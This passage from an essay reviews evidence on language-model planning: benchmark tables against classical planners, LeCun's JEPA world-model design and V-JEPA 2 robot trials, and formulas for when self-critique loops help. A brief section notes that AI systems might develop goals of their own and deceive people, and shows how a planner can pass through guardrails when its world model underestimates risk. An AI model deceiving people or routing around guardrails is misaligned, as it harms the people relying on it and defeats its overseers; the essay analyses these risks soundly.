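Writing a long plan without feedback is a closer test, because the model has to get every precondition right before anyone carries out the first action. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) generated 45 new tasks in each of eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition. These tasks are far larger than those behind the best-known negative results. PlanBench's Blocksworld problems have at most five blocks and need at most 16 steps, while the new ones have up to 477 blocks, and some plans run to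 more than 1,000 steps.

Each model had one attempt per task and no tools. Its prompt contained the full rules in PDDL, the task, a solved example from each of two other domains and a checklist of common mistakes. VAL, the sound verifier introduced earlier, checked the plans. The researchers also ran three classical planners, programs that search for a valid plan, with a limit of 30 minutes per task. In a second version, they replaced every name with a random string. This makes no difference to a classical planner, but a language model can no longer guess what an action does from a word like "unstack".

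The table gives the number of tasks solved out of 45 in each domain. Scorpion Maidu was the best classical planner overall.

| Domain | Scorpion Maidu | GPT-5 | GPT-5, names scrambled | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro, names scrambled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 29 | 21 | 12 | 34 | 31 |
| Childsnack (serving sandwiches) | 23 | 38 | 33 | 44 | 40 |
| Floortile (painting floors) | 21 | 10 | 3 | 25 | 18 |
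| Miconic (running a lift) | 45 | 35 | 28 | 36 | 35 |
| Rovers (exploring a planet) | 31 | 14 | 10 | 16 | 15 |
| Sokoban (pushing boxes) | 22 | 15 | 7 | 15 | 14 |
| Spanner (tightening nuts) | 30 | 45 | 38 | 45 | 44 |
| Transport (delivering packages) | 33 | 27 | 21 | 30 | 34 |
| All 360 tasks | 234 | 205 | 152 | 245 | 231 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro solved more tasks than any of the classical planners, and it solved only 14 fewer when the names were scrambled. GPT-5 solved 53 fewer, a drop of about a quarter, so it relied much more on what the names meant. Models improved quickly between generations. GPT-3.5 solved no tasks, and GPT-4.1 solved 20 with normal names and none with scrambled ones.

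Scrambling doesn't fully disguise a domain. Gemini's written reasoning shows that it consistently recognised Blocksworld, Floortile, Sokoban and Transport from their structure, so it may have drawn on similar problems in its training data. But it never identified the other four domains, where it lost only seven tasks in total, so recognition can't explain most of its success.

The language models were weakest in Rovers, where Gemini solved 16 tasks and a classical planner called LAMA solved 34. They also trailed in Sokoban and in Miconic, where all three classical planners solved every task and Gemini failed on nine. Plan length may be part of the reason. LAMA's longest plans exceeded 800 steps in four domains, and Gemini trailed the best classical planner in three of them: Miconic, Rovers and Sokoban. The domains also differ in other ways, so this evidence is only suggestive.

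Even so, several of the valid plans had more than 200 steps, and GPT-5 found one with 1,729 steps in Miconic. If each action had an independent 1% chance of being wrong, a plan of that length would be valid about once in 35 million attempts. The models' rate of uncorrected errors must be far lower, at least on some tasks. The models could revise their work before answering, and Gemini sometimes reached its limit of 65,536 tokens of reasoning.

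A long plan doesn't always require the model to keep track of a complicated state. In Blocksworld, Gemini often put every block on the table and then built the required stacks from scratch. This makes the plan longer but easier to get right, because after the first phase every block is clear. A critic has to follow whatever plan it receives, so it can't choose an easier one.

Language models also need far more computing power. The classical planners ran on a single processor core with 8 GiB of memory and typically solved a task within seconds. DeepSeek-R1, the open model in the study, needed more than 1,000 GiB of GPU memory and solved only 157 tasks.

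Results still vary a lot between models and tests. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tested models on PlanBench problems written in ordinary language. In a version of Blocksworld with misleading names, Gemini 3 Flash solved about 97% of the problems and GPT-5.4 solved 33%. With help from an external planner, GPT-5.4 solved all of them. GPT-5.4's low score may partly reflect the set-up, because it averaged about 28% across four PlanBench domains, while the smaller and older GPT-5-mini averaged 77%. A language model also scored each plan by comparing it with a reference answer, so it may have rejected valid plans that differed from the reference.

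The claim that language models cannot plan is therefore false for the best current models, at least on problems with written rules. Kambhampati's narrower point, that their plans come without guarantees, still holds. Gemini 3.1 Pro failed on 115 of the 360 tasks, so users would still want to check its answers. Premise 2 looks much weaker for long plans than it did in 2023, since a model is unlikely to satisfy hundreds of preconditions in a row without working out what its actions do. But Corrêa and colleagues stated every effect of every action in their prompts. Without such rules, a mistaken belief about what one command does would spoil every step that depends on it, even if the model kept careful track of everything else.

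## LeCun's case for planning with a learned model of the world

The models that wrote valid plans of several hundred steps had every rule in their prompts. LeCun is more concerned with places such as a kitchen or a road, where nobody has written the rules down and an agent has to learn for itself what its actions do. *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (LeCun, 2022) proposed an agent that would learn this mostly by watching and would use its predictions to choose what to do.

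### Choosing actions by their predicted cost

In LeCun's design, a perception module turns the input from cameras and other sensors into an estimate of the current state, s₀. An actor proposes a sequence of actions, and a world model predicts the state after each one. A cost module then gives each predicted state a number, which is high for states the agent should avoid. The actor adjusts the sequence to lower the total of these numbers, and repeats the process until the total is low. The actor is a planner and the cost module is a critic, although LeCun uses "critic" only for the part of the cost module that learns to estimate future costs.

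For a plan of n steps, the actor looks for the actions a₀, …, aₙ₋₁ that minimise

C(s₁) + C(s₂) + … + C(sₙ), where sₜ₊₁ = Pred(sₜ, aₜ, zₜ).

Pred is the world model and C is the cost. The latent variable z stands for whatever the agent can't know in advance, such as whether the driver in front will turn left or right. The agent can try several values of z and choose the actions with the lowest average cost.

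Suppose a robot has to carry a glass of water across a desk. The short route takes two seconds but passes over a laptop, while the long route takes three seconds and avoids it. The cost is 1 per second, plus 10 if water lands on the laptop. The variable z represents whether the glass slips. If the world model predicts a 20% chance of a slip, the short route has an average cost of 2 + 0.2 × 10 = 4. The long route has a cost of 3, so the robot takes it.

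The agent carries out only the first action or the first few, observes the result and plans again. Replanning limits how far errors can build up, because each new rollout starts from an observed state. Engineers call this method model-predictive control and have used versions of it for decades. LeCun's version differs in that the agent learns the world model and part of the cost function from data.

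Long tasks need predictions at several levels of detail. LeCun's example is a trip from his office in New York to Paris. At the top level, the agent plans to reach the airport and catch a flight. Each of these steps becomes a goal for a lower level, which works out how to leave the building and find a taxi. The 2022 paper does not explain how an agent would learn to divide up a task this way. It assigns the job to a module called the configurator, which LeCun describes as the least understood part of the design.

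### Fixed computation per token

A language model passes every token through the same number of layers, so it uses as much computation on an easy token as on a hard one. In his 2024 Harvard lecture, LeCun gave this as a reason why such models don't really reason or plan. An actor that minimises an objective function can keep searching for as long as the problem requires. In *World Models*, an April lecture at Brown University, LeCun (2026) still described agents built on language models as going straight from a state to an action, with "no way to imagine the effect of actions".

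That description is fair for a model that answers immediately. A reasoning model writes intermediate text first, and can write more of it for a harder problem, so its total computation varies even though the computation per token doesn't. In this text it can propose a step, work out where the step leads and abandon it, which amounts to a search in words. Dubois (2026) argues in *From Tokens to States* that this lets a language model plan further ahead without any change to its architecture.

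LeCun's design still differs from a reasoning model because it separates prediction from evaluation. In his agent, a program compares scores for the predicted results of many action sequences. A reasoning model selects options, predicts their results and evaluates them in one stream of text, and it may stop before reaching a better option.

### Predicting representations instead of pixels

A language model can give every possible next token a probability, but nobody can list every possible next second of a video. LeCun made this point in a debate with Adam Brown, a physicist who works on language models at Google DeepMind. The Decoder quotes him as calling the future "basically an infinite list of possibilities".

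Predicting pixels directly also leads to blurry images. If a car is approaching a fork, a network trained to minimise its average error will blend the two possible futures. Newer video generators avoid the blur by producing one possible future at a time, but they still have to fill in details such as leaves and road texture, which rarely matter to a plan.

LeCun's alternative is the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. One encoder turns the present clip x into a list of numbers sₓ, its representation, and another turns the following clip y into a representation s_y. A predictor then estimates s_y from sₓ, and training reduces the error

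D(s_y, Pred(sₓ, z)),

where D measures the distance between the two representations. The encoder can keep the car's position and speed while leaving out the leaves, and z can record which way the car turned.

The encoders could meet this objective perfectly by giving every clip the same representation, but the predictions would then be useless. Training has to prevent this collapse by keeping the representations informative. It also has to limit how much information z can carry, because otherwise z could contain the representation being predicted.

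Leaving out detail also creates a risk for planning. A crack in a glass may be hard to see and predict, but it matters to a robot about to pick the glass up. LeCun suggests also training the system to predict quantities that developers know are relevant, but this only helps with the quantities they thought of. Eric Xing, president of the university MBZUAI, prefers a design that also reconstructs the original observation. According to French Tech Journal's *What does it mean for AI to understand the world?*, he uses the reconstruction as a check on what the model has learned, not as the goal of training.

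### How much a child sees

LeCun also argues that text contains too little information about the world. He compares the text used to train a language model with what a child sees in 16,000 waking hours, roughly the first four years of life. His figures changed considerably between the two lectures:

| | 2024 lecture | 2026 lecture |
|---|---|---|
| Text used to train a language model | 20 trillion bytes | 90 trillion bytes |
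| Assumed data rate per optic nerve fibre | 10 bytes a second | 1 byte a second |
| Visual data reaching a four-year-old | 1,100 trillion bytes | 110 trillion bytes |
| Child's data compared with the model's | about 50 times as much | about 1.2 times as much |

In both lectures he concluded that the child has seen more data than the model, but by 2026 the gap had almost disappeared. It shrank mostly because he lowered his estimate for the optic nerve tenfold, so the comparison depends heavily on that number.

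Bytes are also a poor measure of how much a learner can learn from data. Successive moments of vision are nearly identical, while a page of a physics textbook can summarize centuries of experiments. Children born blind receive very little visual data, yet they learn through touch and sound how objects behave.

LeCun's argument is stronger for knowledge that text leaves out. In his 2022 paper, he says that much of human common sense appears in no text because people acquire it by interacting with the physical world. More text wouldn't supply that knowledge. However, text is often a complete record of what a software repository contains.

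### Planning for a robot arm

*V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025) tested these ideas on real robots. The team was based mainly at Meta and included LeCun. They first trained an encoder on more than a million hours of internet video by hiding parts of each clip and having the network predict the representations of the missing parts. The video came with no record of anyone's actions.

They then froze the encoder and trained a second network, with 300 million parameters, on less than 62 hours of video of a robot arm. For each frame, the data included the gripper's position, its angle and how far it was open. The change in these values from one frame to the next served as the action, and the network learned to predict the representation of the next frame. The clips included both failures and successes, without labels to distinguish them.

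To give the robot a task, the researchers showed it a picture of the desired result. The software then searched for the actions that minimised

‖P(a₁, …, aₙ; current state) − z_goal‖₁,

where P is the predicted representation after the actions and z_goal is the representation of the picture. The double bars mean the sum of the absolute differences between the two. The software sampled many possible actions, kept those with the lowest predicted cost, sampled again near them and repeated this several times. The robot then carried out the first action, and the process began again from a new camera image.

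The team tested the system on robot arms in two labs absent from the training data. They compared it with Octo, a robot-control model that imitates recorded behaviour, after training Octo further on the same collection of robot data. Each result below covers 20 attempts, ten in each lab.

| Task | V-JEPA 2 with planning | Octo |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 65% | 15% |
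| Grasp a box | 25% | 0% |
| Move while holding a cup | 75% | 15% |
| Move while holding a box | 75% | 70% |
| Pick up a cup and place it elsewhere | 80% | 15% |
| Pick up a box and place it elsewhere | 65% | 10% |

With so few attempts, small differences could be due to chance, but the advantage in picking up and placing objects is too large for that. This advantage supports LeCun's claim that a robot can learn a usable world model mainly from watching and then plan with it in a new place.

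LeCun prefers models that predict representations to models that predict pixels, and V-JEPA 2 was compared with Cosmos, which generates video. In one of the labs, planning with Cosmos took four minutes per action and never succeeded in picking up and placing an object. Planning with V-JEPA 2 took 16 seconds per action and succeeded in 80% of attempts with the cup and 50% with the box. The search with Cosmos covered only a tenth as many candidate actions in each round, which may explain part of its poor performance. The experiment did not test a reasoning language model directing the arm.

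The robot also did less planning than one might infer from the success rates. In the comparison with Cosmos, the search looked only one action ahead. For picking up and placing, the researchers supplied two intermediate pictures, one of the object in the gripper and one of it near its destination, and the software moved on to the next picture after a fixed number of steps. The researchers had therefore already divided up the task, a job LeCun gives to the configurator.

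The world model was also imprecise. In one reaching test, the movement it scored highest was in the right direction but only about half the correct distance. The robot could make up for this by planning again. The researchers had to try several camera positions to find one that worked well, because the model inferred the directions of movement from the image. They also report that predictions become less accurate in longer rollouts, so predicting abstract representations instead of words does not stop errors from building up.

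### Newer work from LeCun's circle

In his April 2026 lecture, LeCun presented LeWorldModel, a JEPA world model that uses a newer method of preventing collapse. The method pushes the representations towards a bell-shaped distribution that is equally wide in every direction, so they can't all become the same.

Mila, an AI institute in Quebec, describes a planner called GRASP that searches for plans with many steps. An ordinary planner adjusts the actions and recomputes the whole chain of predicted states. GRASP also adjusts the intermediate states, with a penalty when one state doesn't follow from the last according to the world model. This lets it work on all parts of the plan at once, and random changes to the states help it avoid getting stuck on a poor plan. Long plans become easier to find, but they can still fail if the world model is wrong.

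Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026) reports that preprints from LeCun's circle in late May supported the goal of JEPA but showed that current models remain brittle. AMI Labs has raised over $1 billion to develop the approach, but outsiders have little evidence to judge it by. Summarising a TechCrunch article from September, ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026) describes considerable secrecy at AMI Labs and other leading developers of world models.

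### What LeCun now grants

In his 2024 slides, LeCun listed reasoning, planning, mathematics and tool use among the things language models are not good for. He begins his April 2026 slides by asking why AI can write code, pass the bar exam and win at the International Mathematical Olympiad but can't clear a dinner table. He also mentions AI systems that prove theorems. He has not withdrawn his view of language models, and in the same slides he advises anyone interested in human-level AI not to work on them.

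He drew a similar distinction in later talks. According to *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026), he told a Paris audience in July that language models handle sequences of symbols well but will not lead to real intelligence. In September he spoke at ECCV, a computer-vision conference, and 雷峰网's *Yann LeCun 万字演讲* summarizes his view as being that language and tokens alone will never enable AI to deal with the physical world. In Seoul in October, he said that AI mostly replays what people already know, except in mathematics and software.

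His claim about agents is still broader than this. Brown University quotes him as saying in April that "almost none" of today's agentic systems can predict the outcome of their actions. For digital work, the evidence is against him. Language models can predict well how some software environments will respond, especially when they can look up the relevant records. Agents also now complete software tasks that take a person about a week. An agent that had no idea what its commands would do would be unlikely to finish a week's work, even if it could run its code and try again.

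The debate with Brown took place before most of these talks, and a video of it, *Do LLMs Understand?* (2025), appeared that December. According to The Decoder, Brown compared training to evolution, in which a simple rule applied on a huge scale produces complex results. He pointed out that models solve Olympiad problems that were not in their training data. He also cited studies suggesting that the networks develop internal pathways for mathematics that nobody programmed. He saw no sign that the gains from more data and computing power were running out.

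Brown's examples are good evidence that predicting tokens can produce reasoning, and LeCun now accepts some of the same achievements in his slides. But the examples come from mathematics, where a short text can state the whole problem, so they aren't evidence against LeCun's point about video, where the input is continuous and most of its detail is irrelevant. A robot's trouble with a dinner table is also weak evidence about whether a language model can check a change to a program.

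### Language models as a special case

Dubois rejects the choice between language models and world models altogether. He defines a world model by its states, its actions and a transition function, and shows that a language model fits the definition. The state is the text so far, each action adds one token, and the transition function returns the text with that token at the end:

T(text, token) = text + token.

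The definition is consistent, but the transition function T doesn't predict anything about the outside world. If an agent writes a command to delete a table, T returns the existing text with the command added, whatever happens to the database. Dubois acknowledges that the transition is trivial and that everything the model has learned lies in how it chooses tokens. His formal result therefore doesn't show that a language model can predict the consequences of actions.

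*An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) gives a more useful account of how the two are related. Suppose a training text records an observation, an action, the next observation and so on:

o₀, a₀, o₁, a₁, o₂, …

The model learns how an agent acts by predicting a₁ from what came before, and how the environment responds by predicting o₁ after a₀. Both are ordinary next-token prediction, which is how the models fine-tuned on text games learned the games' rules.

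Dubois also argues that LeCun confuses what a model takes in and produces with how it represents things internally. Othello-GPT received and produced only moves, but it represented the board internally. JEPA models also resemble language models in design. V-JEPA 2 cuts its video into patches and feeds them to a transformer, the type of network that most language models use, and it differs from those models mainly in what it predicts.

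Dubois places several methods between the two, each changing the prediction target more than the last. Some models predict several tokens at once, others predict a summary of the text to come, and others predict their own next internal state. All of these can still learn from ordinary text. JEPA differs more sharply, in his view, because it needs records of actions and their results. He estimates that about a billion such samples are available, compared with ten trillion tokens of text.

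V-JEPA 2 needed under 62 hours of recorded actions after its training on plain video, which suggests that this gap may matter less than one would expect from the numbers. But those hours covered only one type of robot arm doing simple tasks at a table. Dubois himself agrees with LeCun that language models can't yet plan with an abstract model of the world while acting in it, which is LeCun's ultimate aim.

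### Safety by design

LeCun says his kind of agent would be safer as well as more capable. Its cost function includes guardrails, which are terms that developers write by hand and training can't change. The planner applies them to every predicted state, so it can reject a plan that passes through a dangerous state on the way to a good result. In his 2024 slides, LeCun calls this safety "by design, not by fine-tuning". Fine-tuning a language model makes harmful outputs less likely, but the model has no separate part that checks each predicted state against a fixed rule.

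Separate guardrails would be easier to inspect than a preference spread across billions of parameters, but they are difficult to write. A rule against spilling water on a laptop is simple, but nobody has a formula for harm in general. A guardrail with a finite penalty also only discourages an outcome, without forbidding it. The robot in the earlier example will carry the glass over the laptop whenever it estimates the chance of a slip at below 10%.

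The 2022 design also lets the configurator change the weight of each cost term. LeCun warns that complicated adjustments could make the agent's basic drives, including the guardrails, hard to control.

In the debate, Brown warned that AI systems might develop goals of their own and deceive people. LeCun thought these fears were exaggerated and said language models pose no existential threat at present because they can't really plan. Language models' recent planning results weaken that argument, regardless of the merits of his alternative.

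LeCun's own design also depends on accurate predictions, because the guardrails apply only to states that the world model predicts. Suppose the glass has a 20% chance of slipping but the model puts it at 5%. The predicted cost of the short route is then 2 + 0.05 × 10 = 2.5 instead of 4, so the robot takes it. This is the wrong choice, even though the guardrail is as its developers wrote it and the search found the plan with the lowest predicted cost. Searching through more plans can make this worse, because the search tends to favour plans whose costs the model underestimates.

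LeCun's paper lists several reasons why a world model may be wrong, including too little training data and sensors that miss part of the state. The latent variable can represent uncertainty only among outcomes that the model has learned to predict. Observing the world after each action can reveal a mistake, but the action may already have caused damage.

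## How a critic's errors decide whether a loop helps

Like LeCun's agent, a language model that checks its own plans can choose a bad plan because of a wrong prediction. But its critic can make many mistakes and still be useful. Whether the loop helps depends on how much more often the critic accepts correct plans than wrong ones.

### The acceptance formula

Suppose the planner writes a correct plan with probability p, and the critic accepts correct plans with probability a and wrong ones with probability b. After each rejection the planner starts again from scratch, and the loop runs until the critic accepts a plan. Each try has a probability pa of producing a correct plan that passes and (1 − p)b of producing a wrong plan that passes. The plan that ends the loop is therefore correct with probability

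pa / (pa + (1 − p)b).

Iyengar (2026) derives this formula in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* as part of a method for dividing computing power between writing answers and checking them. The formula is simpler when written in terms of odds, because the loop multiplies the odds that the plan is correct by a/b.

Suppose 40% of first plans are correct (p = 0.4), and the critic accepts 90% of correct plans (a = 0.9) and 30% of wrong ones (b = 0.3). Out of 100 first plans, the critic accepts 36 of the 40 correct ones and 18 of the 60 wrong ones. So 36 of the 54 accepted plans, or 67%, are correct. The odds that a plan is correct rise from 2:3 to 2:1, a threefold increase.

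If a equals b, the loop doesn't improve accuracy, however strict the critic is. A critic that rejects 90% of plans at random only makes the planner produce ten plans, on average, for each one accepted. A critic would have a equal to b if it couldn't predict what actions do and had no other way to spot a fault.

Premise 4 says that the critic repeats the planner's mistakes. The larger the share of mistakes they have in common, the higher b is and the less the loop helps. Suppose half of the wrong plans rest on a mistaken belief that the critic shares, such as that a certain command makes a backup. The critic accepts all of these and still rejects 70% of the other wrong plans, so b rises to 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.65. Accepted plans are then correct 48% of the time, and the loop adds 8 points instead of 27. If the critic shared every mistaken belief, b would be 1 and only 37.5% of accepted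 plans would be correct. That is worse than having no critic, because the critic would still reject some correct plans.

### When another try repeats the mistake

The formula assumes that every try has the same chance of success, but some problems may be easy for a planner and others impossible. In the extreme case, the planner always solves 40 of 100 problems and never solves the other 60. As before, the critic passes 36 correct plans and 18 wrong ones in the first round. The planner then retries the remaining 46 problems and produces the same 4 correct plans and 42 wrong ones. If the critic's verdicts vary from try to try, the critic eventually passes all of them, and the loop ends with 40 correct plans out of 100, the same number as without a critic.

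The critic's first verdicts were still informative. An agent that stopped at the first rejection and asked a person for help would act on 54 plans, of which 67% were correct. Only 22% of the plans that passed in the second round were correct. A critic can protect a user from bad plans even when the planner can't write better ones, as long as the loop can stop without an accepted plan.

Real models are somewhere between the two cases. Iyengar reports that Llama-3-8B-Instruct solves an average problem from the MATH benchmark 27% of the time. If every problem were equally hard, ten tries would produce a correct answer 96% of the time, but the rates measured for each problem give 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems. *Evaluating Self-Correcting Vision Agents Through Quantitative and Qualitative Metrics* (2026) describes agents that solved about 62% of their tasks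 on the first attempt and 79% within five. If the attempts had been independent, the agents would have solved 99% within five. After the third attempt, they mostly reused earlier plans with small changes.

More tries can even do harm. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) had models write short programs until one passed a task's standard tests, then checked that program with a more thorough set. A correct program earned one point, and a wrong program that had passed the standard tests lost up to eight. Even when computing power was treated as free, the best limit on tries was often below ten. Tasks that need many tries tend to be harder, so a program that passes late is more likely to be wrong.

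Asking the critic for several verdicts has a similar limit. Iyengar examined 11,015 wrong answers to maths problems and found that at least six of eight language-model judges accepted a third of them. Using the majority of nine verdicts instead of a single verdict raised the acceptance of correct answers from 93.1% to 95.5% and of wrong ones from 50.7% to 53.4%, so a/b fell slightly. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, the same change cut the acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter. A majority vote, like the one Bohnet and colleagues used, removes mistakes that a critic makes occasionally but reinforces those it makes most of the time.

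### What a limit on tries changes

Real loops stop after a fixed number of tries. If the loop returns nothing at that point, its chance of having returned a correct plan within N tries is

(pa / s) · (1 − (1 − s)ᴺ), where s = pa + (1 − p)b

is the chance that a plan passes. With the same numbers as before, this comes to 36% for one try, 53% for two and 65% for five. With a single try the critic lowers the success rate, since the planner alone succeeds 40% of the time. Iyengar found this effect on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software issues. When an agent had one attempt at each issue, filtering its work through a language-model critic cut the share it resolved from 32.5% to 25.1%. That count treats a refusal as a failure, though, and refusing may be the better outcome when an action can't be undone.

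The DeepMind loop returns its last plan instead of nothing. If each new plan is a fresh, independent try, one round of checking and retrying changes accuracy by

p(1 − p)(a − b),

which is a gain of 14 points in the example. Under these assumptions the loop helps whenever a is greater than b, and false rejections only reduce the gain. Stroebl and colleagues also consider false rejections the smaller problem, because the model can simply try again.

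This reasoning fails if later tries are worse than earlier ones. In *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2025) asked GPT-4 to colour the points of a graph so that no two linked points had the same colour. It succeeded on 16% of graphs at the first attempt but on only 2% after critiquing itself. When it checked colourings, GPT-4 rejected 113 of the 118 correct ones. The loop therefore discarded most of its correct answers and continued until it reached its limit, then returned a later and usually worse answer.

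Later plans can get worse because the planner usually revises a rejected plan instead of starting again. If the critic complains about a fault that isn't there, the planner may introduce a real one while trying to fix it. Reitich (2026), in *Correction and Corruption*, measures both effects of a revision. If c is the share of wrong answers that it corrects and γ the share of correct answers that it spoils, accuracy rises only when

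c > γ · p / (1 − p).

When 75% of the first answers are correct, c has to be more than three times γ, and at 95% it has to be more than 19 times γ. A loop that helped a weak planner can therefore harm a strong one. Reitich applies this to an earlier experiment in which GPT-4 revised its own answers to 200 school maths problems. Its score fell from 191 to 183, so it must have spoiled at least eight correct answers. It had little to gain from revising, because only nine answers were wrong at the start.

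### Is checking easier than planning?

People who expect self-critique to work often appeal to computational complexity. NP is the class of problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution quickly, meaning in time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. To check a colouring, for example, a program looks at each link once, but finding one may take a long search. If the same difference held for language models, a would be much higher than b even where p is low, which is where a loop can help most.

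However, the theory compares the best possible programs for the two jobs, and a language model may be far from the best at either. Stechly and colleagues repeat Kambhampati's objection that computational complexity is irrelevant to the extent that a model works by approximate retrieval. Such a model would check well only where its training data contained many similar checks.

In *Mind the Gap*, Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested when models are better at checking answers than at producing them. They sampled 128 answers to each problem from a model and had the same model judge them. The generation-verification gap is the accuracy of the answers that pass the check minus the accuracy of all the answers. In the first example above, it is 67 − 40 = 27 points. All the models were base models, trained only to predict text.

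On small Sudoku puzzles, the largest Qwen2 model, with 72 billion parameters, gave a correct answer 8.8% of the time. The answers it accepted were correct about three times as often, a gap of 17 points. The 7-billion-parameter version had no gap, although Sudoku is a standard example of a puzzle easier to check than to solve. On factual questions, the gap was below one point at every size, even for the largest model, which answered 41% of them correctly. A model that has learned something false will give it as an answer and accept it when checking.

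Kambhampati's objection fits the smaller models. Song and colleagues suspect that these models' training data contained many checks of maths problems but few of Sudoku grids. The objection fits the largest model less well and is hard to reconcile with Gemini 3.1 Pro's valid plans of several hundred steps. The fact that checking is an easier computation seems to help a model only once it can check reliably.

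Plans can resemble either of these tasks. A Blocksworld plan is like a Sudoku grid, because the prompt contains all the rules. A plan to upgrade a company's database may instead depend on what one command does, which is a factual question. If the model is wrong about the command, checking the plan again won't help.

The gap also tends to shrink as the planner improves. Song and colleagues found that stronger checkers increased it, while stronger generators reduced it because their errors were harder to detect. Similarly, in Iyengar's data on programs, the standard tests passed 1.5% of the wrong programs written by Vicuna-7B, an early open model, and 31% of those written by GPT-4o. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) offers the hypothesis that stronger models make fewer calculation slips, which a second pass catches more easily than a wrong approach. Such slips made up 62% of GPT-3.5's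 errors but only 22% of those of a stronger DeepSeek model, which more often set the problem up wrongly or reasoned badly. The comparison covers only three models.

### Faults that a critic can find without simulating anything

Premise 3, that judging a plan requires predictions, doesn't hold for every fault, even in Blocksworld. The hand can hold only one block, so a plan that starts with an empty hand has to alternate between taking a block and releasing one. The faulty plan that unstacks A and then picks up B takes two blocks in a row, so a critic can reject it from the verbs alone, without tracking where any block is. The faulty plan that puts A on C alternates correctly, so a critic can find its fault only by tracking what is on C.

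Simple checks like this one are useful because they never reject a correct plan. If the alternation rule caught a quarter of the wrong plans, a would be 1 and b would be 0.75, and the loop would raise accuracy from 40% to 47%. Outside Blocksworld, a critic can notice that a plan has no backup step, exceeds its budget or books one person for two meetings at once.

Models still miss many faults of this kind. Song (2026), in *Cross-Context Review*, planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, technical documents and presentation scripts, and asked Claude Opus 4.6 to review them. Given only the finished pieces, it found 37% of the contradictions and 19% of the omissions. An omission may be harder to notice because nothing in the text points to it. More than two thirds of the problems it reported did not match a planted error, although some may have been real faults. The percentages are only a rough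 guide to how a critic would do on plans of action, which the study did not include.

### Mistakes that a model misses in its own work

A critic might fail because it lacks some knowledge or because it has the knowledge and doesn't use it. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, separated the two by placing the same error either in the user's message or in the model's own unfinished reply. The blind spot is

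1 − (accuracy after its own error) / (accuracy after the user's error).

If a model reaches the right answer 80% of the time when the error is the user's and 28% of the time when the error is its own, its blind spot is 65%, the relative drop between the two rates. The average blind spot across 14 open models that do not reason before answering was 64.5%.

The models already had the knowledge they needed in these cases, so small changes could bring it out. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3%. Fine-tuning one model on about 5,300 examples of reasoning that included corrections reduced it by 76%. Tsui traces the problem to training data in which people and models rarely correct themselves. Reasoning models, whose training data contain many corrections, had a small or negative blind spot.

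But Tsui had inserted these errors. When Tsui showed models mistakes they had really made, presented as somebody else's, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. They probably missed the rest because they still believed what had led them to make the mistakes. The blind spot is also a poor explanation for failures in planning loops, because these loops already give the plan to the critic in a separate prompt.

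A model may also favour its own work over that of others, which is called self-preference. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) warns that early studies confused this bias with real differences in quality. A strong model that always prefers its own answers to a weak model's may be right, because its answers may be better. To tell the two apart, *Beyond the Surface* (2025) compares a judge's scores for its own answers with separate "gold" judgments of how good they are.

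A judge's preference for its own answers seems to go beyond a preference for familiar text. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) compares answers that were equally predictable to the judges and measures bias as a ratio, where 1 means no bias. For the most predictable answers, the ratio was 1.48 on coding problems and 1.03 on health questions. The bias was stronger when the judge recognised an answer as its own. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) reports that labelling an answer as the judge's own or as another's also shifts the judge's verdicts, in both directions.

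In a loop, this kind of leniency raises both a and b. If a rises from 0.9 to 0.95 and b from 0.3 to 0.5, the critic rejects fewer correct plans, but the share of accepted plans that are correct falls from 67% to 56%.

### What a fresh context changes

The easiest remedy is to have the same model review the plan in a new session, without the conversation that produced it. In Song's experiment, this scored higher than a second review in the original session, with an F1 of 28.6% against 21.7%. F1 combines the share of planted errors found with the share of reported problems that were planted errors. A single review in the original session scored 27.1%, which is close enough to the new session's score that the difference could easily be chance.

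A new session removes the planner's earlier reasoning, which might otherwise bias the critic. It may also remove useful information, such as which files the agent has already inspected. It can't correct an error that the model learned in training.

### What a second model changes

A different model may make different errors. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, tested 37 models on nine sets of problems, including maths, logic puzzles and factual questions. They measured how much accuracy would improve if a model kept trying until a checker accepted its answer. Models gained least from checking themselves and most from a checker in another family, such as a Llama model checking a Qwen one. The more alike two models' answers were, the more often one accepted the other's wrong answers.

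Self-checking may have added so little partly because the stronger models had already done it. Lu and colleagues searched the models' answers for phrases such as "let me check" and found them in 96% of answers from Qwen3 and 73% from the DeepSeek models, compared with 1–2% from the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models. When a model already checks its work, a small gain from a separate critic doesn't show that self-critique is useless, because the first answer already includes some of the benefit.

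Models from different companies share many mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on one leaderboard and 42% on the other, while random choices would have matched 33% and 13% of the time. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even if they came from different companies and had different designs. Shared errors can also make voting less accurate. In a test of 15 models in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but the majority was right on 84.3%, less than the best single model's 90.5%.

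Multiple-choice questions may exaggerate the problem, since every model can pick the same plausible wrong option. A planner can go wrong in many more ways. But two models can write quite different plans that both depend on the same false assumption about what a command does.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two checkers make the same false acceptance. If they accept wrong plans at rates b₁ and b₂, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, both accept a wrong plan with probability

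b₁b₂ + ρ · √(b₁(1 − b₁) · b₂(1 − b₂)).

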